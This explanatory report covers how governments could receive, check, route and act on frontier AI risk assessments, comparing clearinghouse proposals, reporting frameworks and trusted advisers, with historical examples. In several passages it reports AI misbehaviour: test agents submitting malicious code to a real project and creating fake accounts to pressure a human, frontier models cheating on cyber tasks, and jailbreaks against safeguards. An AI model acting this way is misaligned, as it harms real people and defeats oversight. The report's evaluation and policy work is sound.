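# How governments should receive and coordinate frontier AI risk assessments

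## What is a frontier AI risk assessment, and what should happen once a government has it?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, or close to it. A small number of companies, called developers, train and release them. A model that helps a biologist or a network administrator may also help someone planning an attack, so developers and outside testers examine new models for dangerous abilities and report what they find. A frontier AI risk assessment states, with reasons, what harm a model could cause, how likely that harm is, and how well the model's safeguards (the measures meant to stop it from giving dangerous help or taking dangerous action) would prevent it.

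Governments are responsible for public safety, but most of the people who write these assessments work outside government, so each assessment has to reach an official who can act on it. A channel is the route an assessment takes from its author to that official, including the rules and people along the way. Some channels run through a standing organisation, and others through a single person whom a leader trusts.

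### The kinds of assessment

The most common kind is a test of dangerous capabilities, which measures what a model can do when somebody tries hard to make it do harm. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in 2024 by the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI), then called the AI Safety Institute, describes the main techniques. Testers give a model large sets of questions and tasks, and another model grades the answers against a rubric written by experts. They also give the model software tools and have it work through a long task by itself, often a search for a hidden "flag" on a target computer. Specialists probe it by hand, which is known as red teaming. In an uplift study, researchers compare people using the model with people using only existing tools such as internet search. Automated tests cover the widest range of capabilities, but AISI warns against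 basing strong claims on them alone. Every result also depends on how much effort the testers put into drawing the ability out, through prompts, extra training or added software, so a model can score low because the testers didn't try hard enough.

A score is a finding about risk only if someone links it to a way the model could cause harm, which developers do with thresholds. Under OpenAI's thresholds, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. In August 2026, the company announced that it could not rule out this level for GPT-6 Astra, which was then unreleased. Findings often leave a serious possibility unresolved in this way.

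Tests of safeguards instead assume that the model has the dangerous ability and measure how well the protections hold, usually by attempting jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in the company's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but an attacker can try many times, so the refusal rate doesn't show what share of attackers would be stopped.

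A developer's overall risk report combines both kinds of test. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of developers, describes a common sequence. The developer first checks whether a model crosses a capability threshold and, if it does, judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable with safeguards in place. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview is a typical product. It covers chemical and biological threats, the model's ability to work autonomously, cyber capabilities and the results of external testing, and it explains how the new model changes the analysis in the company's latest Risk Report.

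Evaluators from outside the company that made a model also write reports. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes between checking the developer's work, testing the same claims by different methods, and supplying expertise that the developer lacks. For example, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a firm that tests models for offensive cyber skill, grades results by difficulty. On "Hard" challenges set on real software and hardware, the success rate rose from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39 per cent for Astra, but neither model solved any "Elite" challenge.

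An incident report, unlike all of these, describes harm or a near miss that has already happened. AISI had to write one about itself after its AI agents took sustained action against real people during a cyber test in August, as its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) recounts. In the worst case, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real project and created fake accounts to press a human into approving it. Incident reports are included here with risk assessments because they are sent through the same channels and are often the best evidence of what a model will do outside a test.

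### What one finding contains

On 1 December 2026 AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), a short account of a cyber evaluation. Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated network on which testers can stage attacks. It has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The models began without login credentials and had to gain administrative control of the research section of a fictional company. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the newest model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

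The evaluation does not show that AI can now break into every well-defended company. Help Net Security reports that AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no human defenders watched the network, and one important Windows protection was off because it did not work well with the simulation. The network was small and had no cloud services, unlike most real ones. A misconfigured router also let the models begin further inside the network than the testers intended.

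AISI, however, called its results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), because the new behaviour it saw suggested abilities beyond those it had measured. A larger budget or a human guiding the model could also have improved the results. An official who receives such a finding has to consider both that the test was in some respects easier than a real attack and that the model may be better than the test showed. Press accounts add to the difficulty by reporting different figures. The Jakarta Post gave GPT-6.2 Astra's time as just over five hours, probably that of a single fast run, while Help Net Security gave the median.

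Findings also go out of date quickly. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview had completed an easier range, a weakly defended company network, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended systems. The model failed on another range, called Cooling Tower. A month later, a newer version of the model solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, as Shah reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026). If an assessment takes two months to reach a government, it may describe a model that the developer has already improved.

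### Why governments depend on documents written elsewhere

Before release, nobody can run a model unless its developer allows it. Even AISI, a state body, gets access through voluntary agreements with the companies, according to The Indian Express. Developers also hold the internal test results and employ most of the people who know how a given model was made. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum found that few outside organisations could carry out rigorous and secure assessments.

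Governments have information that developers may lack. To judge whether an ability matters, an analyst needs to know who might use it and against what, and much of that information is secret. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that developers may lack the data or expertise for tests in classified areas. Governments also see attacks across the whole economy, while a developer mainly sees how its own products are used. For example, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) detected a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026 after organisations in several sectors reported them, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*.

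Governments also have legal power. A developer can restrict or withdraw its own model, but it can do little about a rival's model or a vulnerable power grid. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal for an early-warning system in the United States, lists what a government could do with a finding. It could order tests of similar models from other companies, compel a developer to guard a model better against theft, press DNA-synthesis firms to screen their orders, warn allies, or tighten export controls.

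### The six steps of a channel

Any channel, whatever its form, has to perform six steps: submission, triage, verification, routing, decision and reply.

Submission is when the author hands the assessment to a receiving office, the first government office to get it. It needs a known address, a secure connection, a deadline and some legal protection for the sender. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, which drew on interviews with 66 experts, found several of these missing in the United States in 2024. Companies feared that officials would leak trade secrets, many employees and contractors had signed non-disclosure agreements, and voluntary reports had no clear place to go. Without a trusted route, some people who discover a dangerous capability stay silent and others publish too early, which can alert people who would misuse it. Reports also come late when there is no deadline.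 In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a security executive calculates that OpenAI notified Australia of a breach by its agents 84 days after it occurred.

The next step is triage, which means sorting reports by urgency and credibility before anyone examines them in full, so that urgent reports don't wait behind trivial ones. Figures from the NCSC give an idea of the task, although they concern cyber attacks rather than assessments of models. In the year to August 2026 it received 1,831 reports, of which 337 needed its support and 80, or about one in 23, were nationally significant, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. Vague definitions increase the number of reports, since a company that fears liability for leaving something out has reason to send everything.

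Verification is an independent test of whether a finding is true and as serious as its author claims. Test scores can mislead even an honest tester. Constantin reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026) that AISI examined five frontier models for cheating on cyber tasks in July 2026 and found that all five had cheated. The Frontier Model Forum says that repeating a test often exposes errors in how the original testers ran it, or shows that small changes of wording alter the result. Authors may also have a stake in the result. When Anthropic described Mythos Preview as exceptionally dangerous, sceptics accused it of exaggerating, and Epoch AI, a research organisation, gathered all the public evidence it could find to settle the matter. A developer with a release date to meet is tempted instead to understate the danger.

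A government that doesn't verify an assessment risks acting on a false alarm or being falsely reassured. But verification takes time. In the pilot scheme that AISI described in 2024, automated tests took a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a written report. Tests with manual work took one to two weeks, and the deepest examinations took several weeks. Even these examinations do not certify that a system is safe, because AISI considered the science too immature for that.

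Routing means sending the assessment to an agency that can act on it. The Zero Energy finding had an obvious destination in the NCSC, which published a companion post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), and urged organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours instead of days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The NCSC's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, also cautioned that the result did not prove that AI could reliably compromise any hardened organisation. Other risks are harder to route. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* found that cyber and biological dangers matched the duties of existing US agencies, while a model's capacity to deceive people or act autonomously fitted less clearly. Even a correct and verified finding about such a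 capacity can end up in an office that has no authority to use it.

At the decision step, a person with authority chooses to act, ask for more evidence, or leave things as they are. Without this step, many officials know about the danger, and each can assume another is dealing with it. A good decision also states what would change it. For example, after its own incident, AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and named three changes it would make before restarting them: tighter control of internet access, live monitoring, and a review of how it designs tests. It resumed most of its evaluation work around the start of October, after making the changes.

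In its reply, the government tells the sender what it concluded and what it wants done. A developer holding back a release needs to know whether to keep holding it back, and an evaluator needs to know whether it is safe to publish. Replies can also improve the model because, as AISI points out, developers can strengthen safeguards when they learn which attacks succeeded. A sender who hears nothing has less reason to report the next finding to the government and more reason to take it to the press.

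The steps need not happen in strict order. In an emergency, an office may route a report to the responsible agency while verification is still under way, as long as it marks the report as unverified.

### Two arrangements and four tests

A coordinated assessment body is a standing organisation that receives assessments, checks them and passes them to agencies that can act on them. Its staff carry out the early steps under written procedures, and the work continues when individuals leave. The "coordinator" in the 2024 American proposal is one published design. Testing institutes such as AISI, and CAISI in the US Commerce Department, do part of this work.

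A trusted individual adviser is someone a leader consults directly because the leader trusts their judgement, whether or not they hold a formal post. The adviser may be a scientist, an official, an investor or the head of a company. Several of the six steps can take place within one conversation, as the adviser hears of a finding, forms a view of it and tells the leader, who decides.

The two can overlap, since the head of an assessment body may also be someone the leader listens to. The difference is whether the leader accepts the finding because other people could repeat the procedure behind it or because the leader trusts the person who brings it.

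The arrangements can be compared on four tests, which are technical expertise, security, speed, and accountability. These are close to the qualities that *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* recommends for a coordinator, which are technical expertise, good connections to developers and agencies, impartiality, and security. Here, connections matter mainly because they affect speed, and impartiality is part of accountability.

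| Test | What it covers | Observable measures |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Time between discovery and action | Hours from the finding to the receiving office; hours from there to a decision |
| Accountability | Whether outsiders can learn who decided, and on what grounds | Share of decisions with a written record and a named decision-maker; disclosure of advisers' financial interests |
| Expertise | Ability to judge a finding on its merits | Share of findings independently tested before the decision; number of risk areas with a qualified specialist on call |
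| Information security | Protection of dangerous details and trade secrets | Number of people and systems with access to the full finding; known unauthorised disclosures |

Speed is measured from when someone makes the finding, not from when the government receives it, because a channel that discourages reporting is slow even if its officials answer within the hour. Accountability covers decisions to do nothing as well as decisions to act. The count of disclosures should be interpreted with the most caution, because a government knows only about the leaks it detects, and it will tend to detect fewer under an arrangement that keeps no record of who saw a finding.

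## How would a central body receive, check and pass on assessments?

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, the 2024 proposal for an early-warning system in the United States, is the fullest of several designs researchers have published for a coordinated assessment body. A dual-use capability can do serious harm as well as good, such as the ability to find unknown flaws in software. Under the proposal, news of such a capability would pass privately from the people who discover it to the people who can reduce the danger, so that they have as long as possible to prepare before attackers hear of it.

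### How the 2024 clearinghouse works

The proposal gives participants three roles. Finders, who include developers' own staff, contracted evaluators, independent researchers and government testers, discover a capability. The coordinator, preferably an office inside the US government, collects, sorts and forwards their reports. Defenders act on those reports. Many defenders are government agencies, and others are cloud-computing providers, companies that make DNA to order, and developers, who can restrict a model.

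A report would identify the developer and the model, list every dangerous-capability test and its result, describe the safeguards in place or planned, and state how much computing power went into training. It would leave out the model's architecture, training data and training techniques, because these are trade secrets that a thief could use to build a competing model.

Staff would first check each report's subject, for example that a test labelled as biological does concern biology, so that the report goes to the right agency. Reports from developers and well-known evaluators could carry an electronic signature that moves them up the queue. To rank reports by urgency, the proposal recommends adapting a method that Carnegie Mellon University developed for software flaws and that the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, now uses. An analyst answers questions about a flaw, such as whether an attacker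 could automate its use and how much it could harm the public. The answers lead to an instruction such as "Track", "Attend" or "Act". The proposal recommends this method over a rival system that scores severity from 1 to 10, because the scores are subjective and give little guidance on what to do. An AI version would still need agreed definitions, because one official might call a capability "high" risk if they expected it to cause 10 deaths, and another only if they expected 1,000.

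The coordinator would then send the report to a working group for that type of risk. In the proposal's tentative list, the Department of Homeland Security would lead on chemical weapons, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) on biological weapons, the National Nuclear Security Administration on nuclear and radiological weapons, and CISA on both cyber attacks and deception. The coordinator would lead the remaining group, on models that act autonomously. The lead agency would verify the finding and plan a response with the other members, who could include companies and independent specialists. The President and the National Security Council would hear of any threat to hundreds of lives and would take over coordinating the response in the most severe and urgent cases.

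Developers of the most advanced models would have a legal duty to report. A companion memo, *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* (Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, 2024), suggested applying the duty to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (a measure of total computation), a threshold that only a few companies were then expected to reach. Everyone else could report voluntarily through an online form, and whistleblowers would have a separate unit staffed by AI specialists. If Congress did not create a duty to report, the coordinator could sign agreements with individual developers and evaluators. The developers and evaluators would promise complete and accurate information, and the agencies would promise to keep it confidential and use it only for agreed purposes.

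### What the design takes from software security

The model for this process is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the usual way of handling software flaws. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, sometimes through a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon. The maker prepares a fix, and the flaw becomes public once users can protect themselves. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* quotes a standard guide that describes this process as asking "who else should I tell?" until the answer is no one. A central office is meant to make it easier to work out whom to tell.

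The proposal borrows more than the three roles from this practice. Developers would publish a policy for outsiders who report dangerous capabilities, as many software companies do for flaws, and state how quickly they will respond. The proposal also recommends reporting deadlines, citing two American precedents in cybersecurity. A 2022 law requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents to CISA within 72 hours, and federal agencies have one hour to report theirs.

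The comparison works less well once the report has arrived. The owner of flawed software can usually fix it and send the fix to users, but no single company can do the same for a dangerous capability, because others can build models that share it. In the proposal's biological scenario, forecasts suggest that a much wider range of people could produce a similar model within 6 to 12 months. Defences such as better screening of DNA orders or new vaccines could take longer. The proposal acknowledges that early warning helps only if attackers don't yet know that the capability exists or can't get hold of a model that has it.

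Another difference is that publication in software normally comes at the end of the process and benefits users, whereas a detailed account of how a model helps with a biological hazard may never be safe to publish. A slow AI company would then not face the pressure that a publication date puts on a slow software company.

### Why the memo chose the Bureau of Industry and Security

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* lists four possible homes for the coordinator and concludes that none is the obvious choice. Kraprayoon and colleagues chose the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls. The bureau was already receiving test results from developers under a 2023 executive order from President Biden. Its export control work had given it staff who understood AI and computer hardware, and it knew the companies that supply computing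 power. The US AI Safety Institute, which had technical specialists, was in the same department.

The other candidates also had advantages. The AI Safety Institute was part of a standards agency with no regulatory powers, so companies might have been more open with it. CISA had long passed cyber warnings between companies and government. An office in the Department of Energy could use classified testing facilities at the national laboratories, but it was small.

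The memo's choice of the bureau depended heavily on the executive order, and the memo warned that the next administration or a court might overturn the order's reporting rules. The rules relied on a section of the Defense Production Act that earlier governments had used only for limited surveys of the defence industry. The bureau also lacked the staff and the mandate to share what it received with other agencies. When President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, the bureau lost its main advantage over the other candidates.

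By then, much of the government's technical knowledge was in the AI Safety Institute, which became CAISI later in 2025. That November, a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommended making CAISI the lead federal agency for AI risks and funding it accordingly (Egan, Michaels and Withers, *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*).

### A biological finding goes through the clearinghouse

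A hypothetical case shows how the 2024 design might work. A developer plans to release a model in five weeks. On a Monday, a contracted evaluator finds that the model gives serious help with a biological hazard.

The evaluator has signed a non-disclosure agreement, so she tells the developer first. If reporting is mandatory, the developer must then inform the coordinator. The proposal recommends a deadline without setting one, but if Congress copied the 72-hour rule for cyber incidents, the report would be due on Thursday. The first delay could come if the developer's scientists believe the evaluator has overstated the danger. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* found in 2024 that such disagreements had no clear way of being settled. If reporting is voluntary and the developer stays silent, the evaluator can use the whistleblower route, but she may want legal advice first.

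The coordinator's staff should be able to sort the report quickly once it arrives. They know the evaluator, the standard form lists the tests she ran, and they only have to confirm that the finding belongs with the biological working group. They could pass it on by Friday.

The proposal is less clear about who takes charge next. Its list of working groups names HHS as the lead for biological weapons, but its worked scenario names "DoD/HHS", adding the Department of Defense, and has the lead validate the finding in a Defense laboratory. Both departments have relevant laboratories and specialists, so each could reasonably wait for the other to begin. The list also names eleven other offices and committees for the biological group, plus five bodies that would sit on every working group. Sending the report to all of them at once would save time, but someone would still have to assign the work.

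Verification would probably take the longest. AISI's most in-depth pilot tests took several weeks, and laboratory experiments could take longer. If the two departments spend a week agreeing on a plan and the tests take four weeks, the results would arrive around the planned release date.

Meanwhile, the developer can still go ahead. Kraprayoon and colleagues say their plan places no restrictions on how companies operate. The lead agency can ask the developer to wait or to limit access to approved users, but it would need some other law to require either. It could also alert the National Security Council, but it would have to estimate the number of lives at risk using a finding that nobody has verified yet.

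The proposal offers senders confidentiality and legal protection but sets no deadline for a reply. A company that hears nothing for five weeks might take the silence as permission.

Some useful work can begin before verification ends. The developer can tighten security around the model on the first day, and vaccine researchers can find out whether the same ability would help them. Even so, on these assumptions the process takes more than five weeks, and the coordinator accounts for about one day of it. Most of the delay comes from disagreement before the report is sent, uncertainty about who leads, and slow tests.

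### Other ways to arrange the same work

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), which researchers from Google DeepMind helped to write, proposes sending findings to more people from the start. Developers would report to government bodies, other developers, and independent experts in universities and civil society. Only governments would receive details of training runs, data and planned uses, while all three groups would receive test results and information about incidents and safeguards. Developers would receive other companies' reports only if they submitted their own, which would give them a reason to join and stop them from benefiting without contributing.

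In the biological case, rival developers would learn of the finding and could check whether their own models had the same ability. Independent biologists could tell officials whether the danger was realistic. But sharing the finding this widely increases the risk of a leak. The framework also leaves some practical questions open, such as whether a report should be due a fixed time before release or when a model crosses a certain level of capability. It doesn't require a single receiving office, since a biosecurity agency might be the best recipient for biological findings and a cyber agency for cyber findings.

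Both of these designs rely on someone choosing to send a report. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, wanted the government to look for warnings itself. They pointed out that, under the reporting rules of the time, a developer did not have to tell anyone if its staff noticed a worrying ability during training, outside a formal safety test. They recommended that officials regularly interview employees of frontier developers, as inspectors do in aviation and nuclear power. They also recommended placing auditors permanently inside the companies, like the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants, and staffing a hotline with people trained to recognise AI emergencies.

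A new preparedness office would bring this information together, forecast dangerous capabilities and alert the President's national security advisers in an emergency. Wasil and colleagues were particularly concerned that a warning might not get from the first official who hears it to the senior official who can act on it. A junior official may not know whom to tell, and a senior one may not see why an unfamiliar ability, such as automating AI research, is a security matter. The office would therefore write plans with agreed triggers and the names of people to call, and test them in regular drills. In the biological case, an embedded auditor might have heard about the finding on the Monday and already known which official to call.

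A warning could also come before a dangerous ability appears. Several experts interviewed for the 2024 clearinghouse proposal worried that a system built around sudden jumps would miss risks that grow in small steps. *Precursory Capabilities* (2025), by Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, proposes a way to identify those steps. It defines a precursory capability as a skill that a more dangerous one requires, and arranges these skills in zones that lead towards a "red line", the point of unacceptable risk. Under its proposal, developers would tell AI safety institutes, or similar bodies such as the European Union's AI Office, as soon as they identified one of these skills and before they released the model. The closer a skill was to the red line, the more strictly the institutes would protect the information. The institutes would also alert each other if the recipient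 could keep the information secure.

The zones are hard to draw because a skill needed to cause harm may also be needed for ordinary research, and a model may have it for years without coming close to the red line. If the zones start too early, officials will receive many false alarms.

The designs described so far mainly move information towards governments. Hersman (2026) argues in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* that developers also need information that only governments have. Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, wrote this in July 2026, shortly after the government had forced Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model. She proposed an AI Threat Fusion Center, a standing body in which cleared staff from government and industry would exchange classified information. Companies would contribute their findings about capabilities, dangerous prompts and suspicious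 patterns of use. In return, they would learn how hostile groups try to obtain weapons, which would help them design better safeguards. The centre would also run classified tests of models.

Hersman would start with biological risks, because companies and agencies already had ways to share information about cyber threats and had nothing comparable for biology. The centre would stay separate from law enforcement and foreign intelligence collection, and the government could not use what companies shared to punish them. This protection might encourage companies to speak openly, but if the centre learned that a developer was ignoring a serious danger, a regulator might be unable to act on that information. Hersman left open which agency should host the centre.

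Egan and colleagues proposed combining some of these ideas within existing institutions. CAISI would supply technical knowledge and test models, while a working group led jointly by the White House science office and the National Security Council would coordinate policy. The group would report regularly to Congress, so legislators could ask what officials had done with a warning. They also called for legal protection for AI whistleblowers, plans for particular emergencies, and a review after each serious incident. Sharing would be voluntary at first, but officials would prepare a plan for compulsory reporting in case that failed.

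| Design | Who receives | Who verifies | Who decides | What the sender gets back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearinghouse (*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*) | A government coordinator | The lead agency for that risk | The lead agency, or the President and National Security Council in the gravest cases | Confidentiality and legal protection |
| Responsible reporting (Kolt and colleagues) | Government bodies, participating developers and independent experts | Government bodies, with outside auditors if needed | Each government body and developer, within its own powers | Other developers' findings on risks and safeguards |
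| Emergency preparedness (Wasil and colleagues) | A preparedness office, through interviews, auditors and a hotline | Embedded auditors and trained hotline staff | Senior security officials, following prepared plans | Possible protection or rewards for whistleblowers |
| Warning zones (Apollo Research) | AI safety institutes and similar bodies | Not specified | Developers, if a zone triggers their own safety policy | Protection that increases with the sensitivity of the finding |
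| Threat Fusion Center (Hersman) | A classified centre run jointly with industry | The centre, with government partners | Existing agencies and the companies themselves | Threat intelligence and protection from liability |
| Stronger CAISI (Egan and colleagues) | CAISI | CAISI | Federal agencies, coordinated by a working group | Legal protection for whistleblowers |

Most of these designs are weakest in the "who decides" column. They cover how a warning should reach an agency in much more detail than who may stop a release.

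### Objections and replies

A central office could receive more reports than it can read. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* estimates that 15 staff with an annual budget of $8 million could handle between 100 and 1,000 reports a year, or up to about 67 each. It assumes that 5 to 10 companies produce most of the reports and test their models roughly every three months. To avoid overload, it proposes keeping the subject narrow, using a standard form, giving priority to trusted senders and hiring more people if the volume rises. But keeping the subject narrow will be hard, because many of the experts interviewed for the proposal thought existing definitions of a dangerous capability were too vague. The assumption of quarterly testing also looks dated, given how much Claude Mythos Preview improved in a month.

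Another worry is that a coordinator adds a stop between the finder and the agency that can help. According to the proposal, companies could still contact an agency directly if they already knew the right person, and sending a report to a whole working group is quicker than approaching each agency in turn. The invented case supports this argument, since sorting took little of the total time. A day's delay would be more serious in a fast-moving cyber emergency.

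Developers may also have little reason to report honestly. A report can expose trade secrets, damage a company's reputation or provide evidence for a lawsuit. Kolt and colleagues add that a duty to disclose test results may lead some developers to test less thoroughly. Among other measures, they suggest protecting developers from liability, leaving the developer's name out of reports shared with other companies, and taking a deposit that each company gets back gradually if it takes part in good faith. They would also penalise false reports where the law requires reporting. Kraprayoon and colleagues argue that the few companies subject to the duty could afford to comply.

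None of these measures fully deals with a company that avoids finding out what its model can do. A penalty for false reports has no effect if there is no result to report, and liability protection matters only to companies with something to disclose. The interviews and embedded auditors that Wasil and colleagues recommended address this better, because an official inside the company can ask why it has not run a test. These methods are also more intrusive, and auditors who spend years inside one company may start to see its problems as the company does.

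An office that holds every developer's most worrying findings would be an obvious target for foreign spies. The clearinghouse proposal would limit the damage from a breach by collecting only what triage requires and labelling information by sensitivity. Kolt and colleagues suggest sending different findings to different agencies, which would mean that one break-in exposed less. But their framework also gives test results to other companies and outside experts, who would each have to protect their copies.

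Political pressure is harder to guard against. Ministers or officials close to a particular company could press the coordinator to play down a finding, or to exaggerate one about a rival. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* says that funding and staffing should protect the office's independence, but doesn't explain how. It considers a coordinator outside government, which could start work without a new law and might hire more easily, but prefers a government office, partly because of the national security information involved. Hersman's centre would give companies a share in its governance, which might protect it from a hostile administration but would also let the companies influence the body that examines them. The regular reports to Congress that Egan and colleagues recommend seem more promising, because an official who suppressed a finding would have to mislead legislators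 as well.

### What governments have adopted

By July 2026, the United States had adopted parts of these designs without creating a central clearinghouse. According to Hersman, CAISI was testing models and receiving information from developers on a voluntary basis. Its work resembles the government testing capacity that Congress would have funded under the 2024 proposal. Hersman also notes that another research group, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, was still calling on the government to name a "federal fusion point" for information about AI risks, so no office seems to have had that role. The Bureau of Industry and Security had stopped receiving mandatory reports when the Biden order ended.

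Some links between agencies and between countries also resemble the designs. The NCSC's advice after the Zero Energy test is similar to what a lead agency would issue after a report from the coordinator. CAISI works with AISI, and both could use an international network of AI safety institutes that began in 2024. Members could send each other the alerts that Apollo Research proposed through this network, although its existence does not show that they do.

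A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 came closest to Hersman's proposal. It gave agencies 120 days to build partnerships with AI companies for sharing threat intelligence, testing models together, vetting staff and securing data centres. Hersman welcomed it but thought it focused too much on cyber threats and relied on separate arrangements. The memorandum did not create a permanent classified channel for biological, chemical or nuclear risks.

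## How have personal advisers and expert bodies performed in other fields?

Most central bodies for AI findings are not yet operating in practice, so the best evidence about them comes from other fields. Governments have relied on expert bodies and personal advisers for decades in war, intelligence, public health and aviation. Inquiries and historians have examined several of the results in detail.

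### The case for a trusted adviser

An adviser with direct access can tell a leader about a danger within minutes of hearing about it. The leader can ask questions until the finding makes sense, which is hard to do with a written summary that has passed through several offices. The adviser can also be candid in private, and say that a company is exaggerating or that nobody knows. Officials writing for wide circulation choose their words knowing that the document may leak or turn up in an inquiry. Few people need to know the secret, and the leader is more likely to act on a warning from someone whose judgement has been right before. Recent advisers of this kind include the British prime minister's AI adviser and the US president's "AI czar".

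Cummings, who has an interest in the subject as a former chief adviser to the British prime minister Boris Johnson, gives a wartime example in *People, ideas, machines VII*. In June 1940 Winston Churchill summoned R. V. Jones, a 28-year-old physicist in scientific intelligence, to explain his evidence that German bombers were following radio beams to their targets. Senior people in the room doubted him. Jones recalled in his memoir that when an officer proposed cancelling the flight to look for the beams, he replied that the Prime Minister had ordered it. The aircraft found the beams that night, and the Royal Air Force set about jamming them. Without Churchill's personal interest, a junior scientist might have spent weeks persuading his superiors. Jones also had the advantage that a single flight could test his claim.

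### The case for a body

An expert body can employ separate specialists in biological hazards, network intrusions and a model's capacity for deception, which no single adviser can judge equally well. Because its members have to convince each other, they write down their reasons, which outsiders can then check for errors. The record can also include any disagreement among members, so the leader learns when the experts are divided.

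When a leader leaves office, an expert body also remains in place, while a personal adviser usually loses influence. The successor may rely on a different adviser, or none, and may not know what warnings the previous leader received.

Expert bodies are generally slower than personal advisers, but they don't have to be. During the Suez crisis of 1956, the heads of the US intelligence agencies met to assess a threatening note the Soviet Union had sent to Britain and France. Their staff produced a draft in about 30 minutes and the agency heads approved it within a few hours, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004). The staff and agency heads already had a procedure and the authority to use it.

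### Lindemann, Tizard and Churchill

The best-known warning against personal advisers concerns Frederick Lindemann, the Oxford physicist who had taught Jones and was Churchill's closest scientific adviser. It comes from C. P. Snow, a novelist who had trained as a scientist and had selected scientists for war research. In *Godkin Lecture Series at Harvard University; Lecture #1* (Snow, 1960), he contrasted Lindemann with Sir Henry Tizard, a chemist who had become a senior government scientist. Snow argued in the lectures, published as *Science and Government*, that in every advanced country "a handful of men" make the gravest technical choices in secret, often without understanding them.

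The committee Tizard led in the mid-1930s was a success. Britain had almost no defence against bombers, and the Air Ministry asked him to lead a small group of scientists to look for one. He chose A. V. Hill, a physiologist who had won a Nobel Prize, and Patrick Blackett, a physicist who would later win one. Both had served in the First World War, and Tizard wanted people who could talk to officers. Radar then existed only as a few primitive experiments, but the committee decided that nothing else offered any hope. About a year before anyone could run a decisive test, it recommended going ahead with radar and preparing officers to use it. The Air Ministry accepted the advice, and fighter pilots practised interceptions while engineers were still building the radar stations.

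In 1935 Churchill, then out of office, joined a committee on air defence senior to Tizard's, on condition that Lindemann joined Tizard's. According to Snow, Lindemann at once attacked the priority given to radar. He wanted more work on infrared detection and on aerial mines, which would hang in the path of bombers. In a passage quoted by the blog Chicago Boyz, Snow describes twelve months in which Tizard let Lindemann register his disagreements and carried on. In 1936 Hill and Blackett resigned in protest, and the minister re-formed the committee without Lindemann.

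Lindemann's and Tizard's influence depended on who was in power. *The Policy Clash* (Snow, 1961) recounts that when Churchill became prime minister in 1940, Lindemann gained great influence over scientific policy and Tizard lost his. Snow called this "court politics", meaning the exercise of power through one person who holds a great deal of it. He considered Lindemann and Churchill the purest example (quoted in The Washington Times, 2013).

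Snow's main evidence was a March 1942 paper in which Lindemann estimated how many German homes British bombers could destroy. Churchill received the estimate directly. Tizard and Blackett checked it and concluded that it was several times too high, but the bombing campaign went ahead. The Harvard Crimson's *Snow Continues Parable of Government Policy* (1960) reported the lecture in which Snow told this part of the story. He offered it as a parable about secret decisions and did not claim to have a remedy. In the first lecture, he had said he knew of nobody who had reached the right answers.

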